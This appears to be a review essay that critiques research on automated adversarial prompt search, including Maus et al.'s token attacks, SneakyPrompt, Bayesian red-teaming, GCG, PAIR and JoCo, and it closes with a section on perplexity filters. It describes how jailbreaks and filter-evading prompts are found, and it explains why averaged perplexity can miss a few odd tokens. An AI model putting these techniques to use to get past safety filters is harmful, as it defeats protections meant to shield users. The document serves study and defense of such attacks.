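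That test would be easy. The vocabulary has about 1.2 billion pairs of tokens, too many to check in advance, but a finished four-token prompt has only six pairs and four triples. Generating five pictures for each, 50 in total, would show whether the effect needs all four tokens or comes from an obvious pair.

Other prompts look similar. One that turns the ocean into sports cars begins with "jaguar", a make of car as well as an animal. But "louisiana argonhilton deta", which draws lizards, and "turbo lhaff✓" have no such explanation. The results seem to include both prompts whose link to the target a person could work out and strings that work for reasons internal to the model. The difference hardly matters to someone trying to get past a filter that checks words individually, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the added words have nothing to do with the target. The published success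 rates do not distinguish the two kinds.

### The text experiments

In the first version of the paper, Maus and colleagues attacked OPT-125M, a language model tiny even for early 2023, and limited its replies to 10 tokens. Each search could try up to 3,000 prompts. They report that TuRBO and Square Attack both consistently found prompts that made the model continue "I am sad" cheerfully and "I am happy" negatively. In the letter-counting task, the targets were the common English letters a, e, i, f and t and the rarer q, y and z. We can't learn much about chatbots from either task, since OPT-125M wasn't trained to follow instructions and 10 tokens leave little room for a coherent reply.

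The revised version replaced these tests with attacks on Vicuna 13B, which is about a hundred times larger. The attacker's six tokens went in front of one of eight ordinary requests, which included a school mathematics problem, a poem about cats and a slogan for a Taiwanese restaurant. Maus and colleagues ran 20 searches with different random seeds for each request and added random search as a baseline. The aim was to raise the perplexity of the reply, as computed by GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model:

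$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and $q$ is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to each token $w_i$ given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Maus et al. plotted the highest log perplexity found so far against the number of queries. This shows how far the search raised the score, but it is not a success rate like those for images.

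Some of the resulting replies make sense, although Maus and colleagues describe the replies as nonsensical or irrelevant. One request asked Vicuna to correct the grammar of a sentence beginning "People needs a safe environment to live in". With "oral geschichte ' efficient ding once" in front, all three published replies are in fluent German and convey the meaning of the corrected sentence. GPT-2 learned mostly from English text, so it assigns good German a low probability, and the loss fell even though the replies made sense. "Geschichte" and "Ding" are also ordinary German words, for "story" and "thing", so the prompt contains a fairly plain hint. Maus and colleagues note that "geschichte" is German, and add that Vicuna doesn't reliably switch to German if the apostrophe is missing.

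Putting "cod irs theorem fit lay pg" before the mathematics problem led Vicuna to cite a nonexistent "Codirras-Wagner Theorem". The reply's sentences are grammatical and would mislead a reader more than gibberish would. A request to convert movement commands into a list of actions produced gym routines after one set of tokens and, after another, the word "default" repeated over and over. The repetition is nonsense to a reader, but its perplexity should be low because a language model can easily predict it after the first few words.

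Perplexity measures how improbable a reply is under GPT-2, so it doesn't reliably show whether the reply is nonsense. The experiments still show that six tokens can derail an instruction-following chatbot on harmless requests. They did not test whether a model could be made to produce anything it had been trained to refuse.

### A single example from DALL-E 2

Maus and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations, the need for a graded loss and the reliance on open models. Because of the second, their central claim about closed models rests on a single demonstration. DebugML shows three DALL-E 2 pictures for "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken a picture of the ocean", all with planes, and one picture for each of the first four tokens alone, none with a plane. Maus and colleagues do not report how many prompts they tried on DALL-E 2 or how many failed.

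If this prompt works because its words suggest wartime aircraft, any generator trained on captioned photographs might respond the same way, so its transfer is not very surprising. A string such as "turbo lhaff✓" would have been a harder test of transfer, because whatever makes it work may be specific to Stable Diffusion.

Zhu and colleagues did measure transfer for their own plain-English prompts. They optimized 50 prompts on Stable Diffusion and then fed them to other generators. ResNet101 mislabeled 73 percent of the resulting pictures from Stable Diffusion, 58 percent from DALL-E 2 and 53 percent from DALL-E 3. Those prompts describe unusual scenes without changing the subject of the picture, so these figures can't replace the missing transfer rates. But the same procedure, with a few dozen prompts and a couple of hundred pictures per generator, would have been affordable even at commercial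 prices. At the 12 cents per picture that Zhu and colleagues give for DALL-E 3, 200 pictures cost 24 dollars.

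## Its place among early automated prompt attacks

Several research groups automated the search for prompts between 2022 and 2024. Their methods differ in what they change (single tokens or whole sentences), what feedback they need (gradients, a score or the model's text) and how they choose the next candidate. Maus and colleagues change tokens, need only a score and use a surrogate model to choose the next candidate.

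### Prompt search for a useful purpose

A year earlier, Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of search to make models more accurate. In *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, they looked for short strings that, when placed before a sentence, improve a language model's classification of it. They treated GPT-3 and an older model, RoBERTa, as black boxes, using only their predictions.

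For each position in the string, the method keeps a probability for every candidate token. It samples several strings, measures the loss of each on labeled sentences, and estimates a gradient for the probabilities:

$$\mathbf{g}_i = \frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\big(\mathcal{L}(T^{(k)}) - \bar{\mathcal{L}}\big)\,\nabla_{\mathbf{p}_i}\log P(t_i^{(k)})$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ holds the probabilities for position $i$, $T^{(k)}$ is one of the $I$ sampled strings, $t_i^{(k)}$ is its token at that position, and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average loss. If three strings have losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the average is 0.7, so the update makes the tokens in the first string more likely and those in the last less likely. This technique, called a policy gradient, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward.

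Diao and colleagues limited the choice to 50 to 200 candidates because larger vocabularies made their search unstable. The embedding-based search could draw on a far larger vocabulary.

Black-box tuning, an earlier method, searched a continuous space, but Diao and colleagues pointed out that commercial services accept only text, so an outsider could not submit the vectors it found. Maus and colleagues removed this obstacle by projecting each vector to a real token.

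### Two methods from May 2023

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, attacked the safety filters that image generators use to block violent or sexual pictures. Their team and Maus's each describe the other's work as concurrent. SneakyPrompt starts from a prompt that the filter blocks and replaces only the offending words. The new prompt must pass the filter and still produce much the same picture. A reinforcement-learning agent picks the replacements and is rewarded for meeting each requirement.

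A filter gives only a yes-or-no result, and Maus and colleagues feared that such feedback would be too sparse for their search. SneakyPrompt adds a score for each image that passes the filter, based on how closely the image matches the blocked prompt. To compute this score, the attacker must run a text encoder locally, either the generator's own or a similar one.

In a harmless demonstration, Yang and colleagues added a filter against cats and dogs to DALL-E 2, and prompts with made-up words in place of "cat" still produced images of cats. They also got past DALL-E 2's own filter. That second result is more direct evidence about a deployed defense than the 2023 image experiments provide, because the researchers in those experiments built their own list of banned tokens.

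The method most similar to the token search also appeared in May 2023, in Lee, Lee and colleagues' *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do.) They used a Gaussian process to look for inputs that make chatbots give offensive replies. They wanted to find many different failures, whereas Maus and colleagues wanted the single prompt with the lowest loss.

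Their search begins with a pool of readable sentences, taken from recorded dialogues or written by a language model. The largest pool has a million. A separate network turns each sentence into an embedding, and the Gaussian process uses these embeddings to predict how offensive the chatbot's reply will be. The search maximizes

$$f(u) - \lambda\, g(u)$$

where $u$ is an input and $f(u)$ is a classifier's score for the reply, between −1 and 1, with positive scores counting as offensive. The term $g(u)$ measures how much the wording of $u$ and the failures found so far overlaps, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. The program can compute $g$ exactly without querying the chatbot, so only $f$ needs a surrogate. Subtracting $\lambda g$ shifts the prediction and leaves its uncertainty unchanged.

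For example, suppose the surrogate predicts 0.6 for one sentence and 0.5 for another, with equal uncertainty, and their overlaps are 0.7 and 0.3. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, subtracting $\lambda$ times the overlap gives values of 0.25 and 0.35, so the search tries the second sentence even though the surrogate predicts a slightly milder reply to it.

A stronger version also replaces individual words. Scoring every possible edit of every sentence would take too long, so this version uses two Gaussian processes. The first predicts the best score each sentence could reach through editing, which guides the choice of sentence, and the second compares edited versions of that sentence.

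Lee and colleagues tested this on BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot from Facebook, with 20,000 queries and the pool of a million sentences. Randomly chosen queries produced offensive replies 0.8 percent of the time. The best baseline, a language model fine-tuned on known failures, reached 12.0 percent, and the best Bayesian version reached 41.2 percent, or about 8,200 failures. The baseline also had the advantage of using the chatbot's replies to the entire pool, which it needed before it could start and which the query budget doesn't include.

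The gain was much smaller with a pool of conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. A surrogate helps most when failures are rare, and in this pool, simply sending the inputs that a classifier rated most offensive worked 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent for the best Bayesian version.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test after removing every input that the classifier rated offensive, to check whether the search was just finding rude questions that get rude answers. The success rate on the largest pool fell to 15.6 percent, but the best baseline's rate fell to 5.4 percent, so the method kept nearly all of its relative advantage. As in the image experiments, the same classifier was used to guide the search and count the successes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce false positives and suggest adding human raters.

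Each point in the pool is a different sentence, so this search doesn't waste queries on vectors that all project to the same prompt. But it also can't stray far from the pool, so it would be very unlikely to find anything like "turbo lhaff✓".

### The turn to jailbreaks

From mid-2023, much of this research moved to jailbreaks, prompts that get a safety-trained model to produce what it would normally refuse. In July, Andy Zou and colleagues released GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, describe its loss as the negative log probability of a reply that begins by agreeing to the request. This probability changes gradually even while the model still refuses, so the search can rank failed prompts by how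 close they came to working.

GCG uses the model's gradients to pick promising token replacements, so it needs access to the weights. Researchers still use it as a standard test. In 2026, Najmuldeen and Mousavi ran it for 150 steps, and it succeeded on 28 percent of harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta.

Patrick Chao and Eric Wong, who co-wrote the February 2023 paper, took a different approach that October. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which one language model writes prompts to attack another and a third judges each reply. If an attempt fails, the attacking model receives its own prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. PAIR needs neither gradients nor a finely graded score, since the attacking model can use the text of the refusal to revise its prompt.

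Chao and colleagues report that PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88 percent of 100 harmful requests, with an average of 10 queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56 percent with 256,000 queries. Against models with more extensive safety training, PAIR succeeded on 4 percent of requests for Llama 2 and none for Claude 2.

PAIR's reported average of 10 queries on Vicuna leaves out the failed runs, each of which used the full allowance of 90. Including them brings the total to about 22 queries per success. On Llama 2, the reported average is 56 queries, but the total with failed runs is about 2,200 per success.

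GCG's 256,000 queries come from 500 steps with 512 candidate strings each, all run on a local copy of the model. In a second test, on 50 requests, Chao and colleagues list 5,120 queries for GCG, one-fiftieth as many, with 98 percent success on Vicuna. Their claim of a more than 250-fold improvement matches this smaller number. PAIR needs far fewer queries than GCG by either count, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which count is used.

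They also write that token-level attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries, shortly after citing the February 2023 paper as an example. That figure is too high for the 2023 paper's own searches. The hardest image task allowed 10,000 prompts with five pictures each, or 50,000 outputs, and the other tasks allowed half as many. The total exceeds 250,000 only if it includes the scan for banned tokens, which was done to enforce the experiment's rules. The figure does fit GCG as they ran it in their main test.

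Even 50,000 outputs is far more than PAIR's 10 queries, but the two numbers come from different tasks. Maus and colleagues mention jailbreaking as a possible use of their method but didn't test it, so their results don't show how many queries a jailbreak would take or whether the search would find one.

Chao and colleagues also took more care in choosing a judge for PAIR. They compared six candidates with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 replies. The one they chose wrongly reported a jailbreak in only 7 percent of harmless cases but missed 47 percent of real jailbreaks, so their success rates may be too low. The image experiments in Maus et al. include no comparable check of the ResNet18 classifier.

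### Learning from the whole output

The token search discards a great deal of information, because its surrogate sees only the average loss and never the pictures. JoCo, which Natalie Maus and three researchers at Meta presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, also learns from the pictures. *Joint Composite Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* treats the problem as two functions in a row:

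$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

The function $h$ turns a prompt $x$ into a picture, and $g$ turns the picture into a score. A 224-by-224-pixel picture with three color channels contains 150,528 numbers, too many for an ordinary Gaussian process to predict. JoCo therefore trains one neural network to compress the prompt's embedding and another to compress the picture. One Gaussian process predicts the compressed picture from the compressed prompt, and a second predicts the score from the compressed picture. JoCo trains all four models together, so the compression tends to keep whatever helps predict the score. The search still picks its candidates inside a TuRBO trust region.

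JoCo reuses several of the 2023 image tasks. On the task of turning an ocean into aircraft, an ordinary Gaussian process predicted the scores of held-out prompts poorly, with an error of 6.81 compared with JoCo's 3.47. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so if these are natural logarithms, the errors correspond to being wrong by factors of about 900 and 32, respectively.

The deep kernel barely helped the ordinary model on the image tasks, but it cut the model's error from 14.4 to 6.4 on a simulation of pollution spreading along a channel. The useful information for the image prompts seems to have been in the pictures.

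JoCo beat TuRBO, random sampling and two other methods on all nine of its test problems, with 40 runs for each. This is much firmer evidence than the 2023 success rates, which came from single runs. One new task was to find four tokens that make an open language model produce abusive text. The score was the probability that a reply was toxic multiplied by the probability that it was sensible, angry English, so that mere strings of swear words would not score well. JoCo found better prompts much sooner than the other methods on this task, but its prediction error on held-out prompts was only about 1 percent lower, so better predictions can't fully explain its success.

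Some later attacks on safety-trained models used tokens, and others used readable text. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase et al. (2024) queried a commercial service to make GPT-3.5 produce harmful strings that attacks transferred from other models could not elicit. In *GASP*, Basani and Zhang (2024) used Bayesian optimization, as Maus et al. had, but to choose among readable endings written by a language model.

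| Method | What it changes | Feedback it needs | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues, 2022 | Tokens before a sentence | Predicted classes | Estimated gradients |
| Maus and colleagues, February 2023 | Four to six tokens | Score of the output | Gaussian process, trust region |
| Yang and colleagues, May 2023 | Blocked words in a prompt | Filter's verdict, picture's similarity | Reinforcement learning |
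| Lee and colleagues, May 2023 | Readable sentences from a pool | Score of the reply | Gaussian process, reward for diversity |
| GCG, July 2023 | Tokens after a request | Model's gradients | Gradients |
| PAIR, October 2023 | Whole prompts | Reply and verdict | A language model |
| JoCo, 2024 | Four tokens | Output and its score | Two Gaussian processes, trust region |
| GASP, 2024 | Readable endings | Score of the reply | Gaussian process |

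### Why unreadable prompts are easier to catch

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that are too improbable under a language model. Optimized token strings are easy for it to catch because nothing in the search favors likely sequences of words. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites earlier work that found nearly 90 percent of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000. In their text experiments, Maus and colleagues tried to raise the perplexity of the reply, not of the prompt.

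Chao and colleagues measured how a perplexity filter affects attacks. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests, so that the filter would block none of them. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 56 to 3 percent, while PAIR's fell only from 88 to 81 percent. PAIR's prompts are readable, but the filter still cut its success rate on GPT-3.5 from 51 to 17 percent.

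Pratap and colleagues tested fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios, on six open models released by 2026. Their perplexity filter, built to catch strange strings, caught none of them in 3,000 trials. The trials reused the same 100 prompts across the six models and five thresholds, so they amount to fewer than 3,000 independent tests. They still show that such a filter can be useless against jailbreaks written in ordinary prose.

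Maus and colleagues did not run a perplexity filter on their prompts, and neither of these later tests included those prompts. A string like "louisiana argonhilton deta" looks easy to catch by itself, but a few odd tokens in front of a long, normal request would be harder to catch because perplexity is averaged over the whole text.

Suppose a language model gives each odd token a probability of one in 50,000, and the rest of the request has a perplexity of 30. Six odd tokens before a 60-token request raise the overall perplexity to about 59, far below a threshold of 1,000. If the filter scores ten tokens at a time, the first window has a perplexity of about 2,600, which exceeds the threshold. A filter that scores short windows would probably catch many of the text prompts. Image prompts are harder to judge because people often type lists of keywords into image generators, and a strict threshold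 would block some of those lists too.
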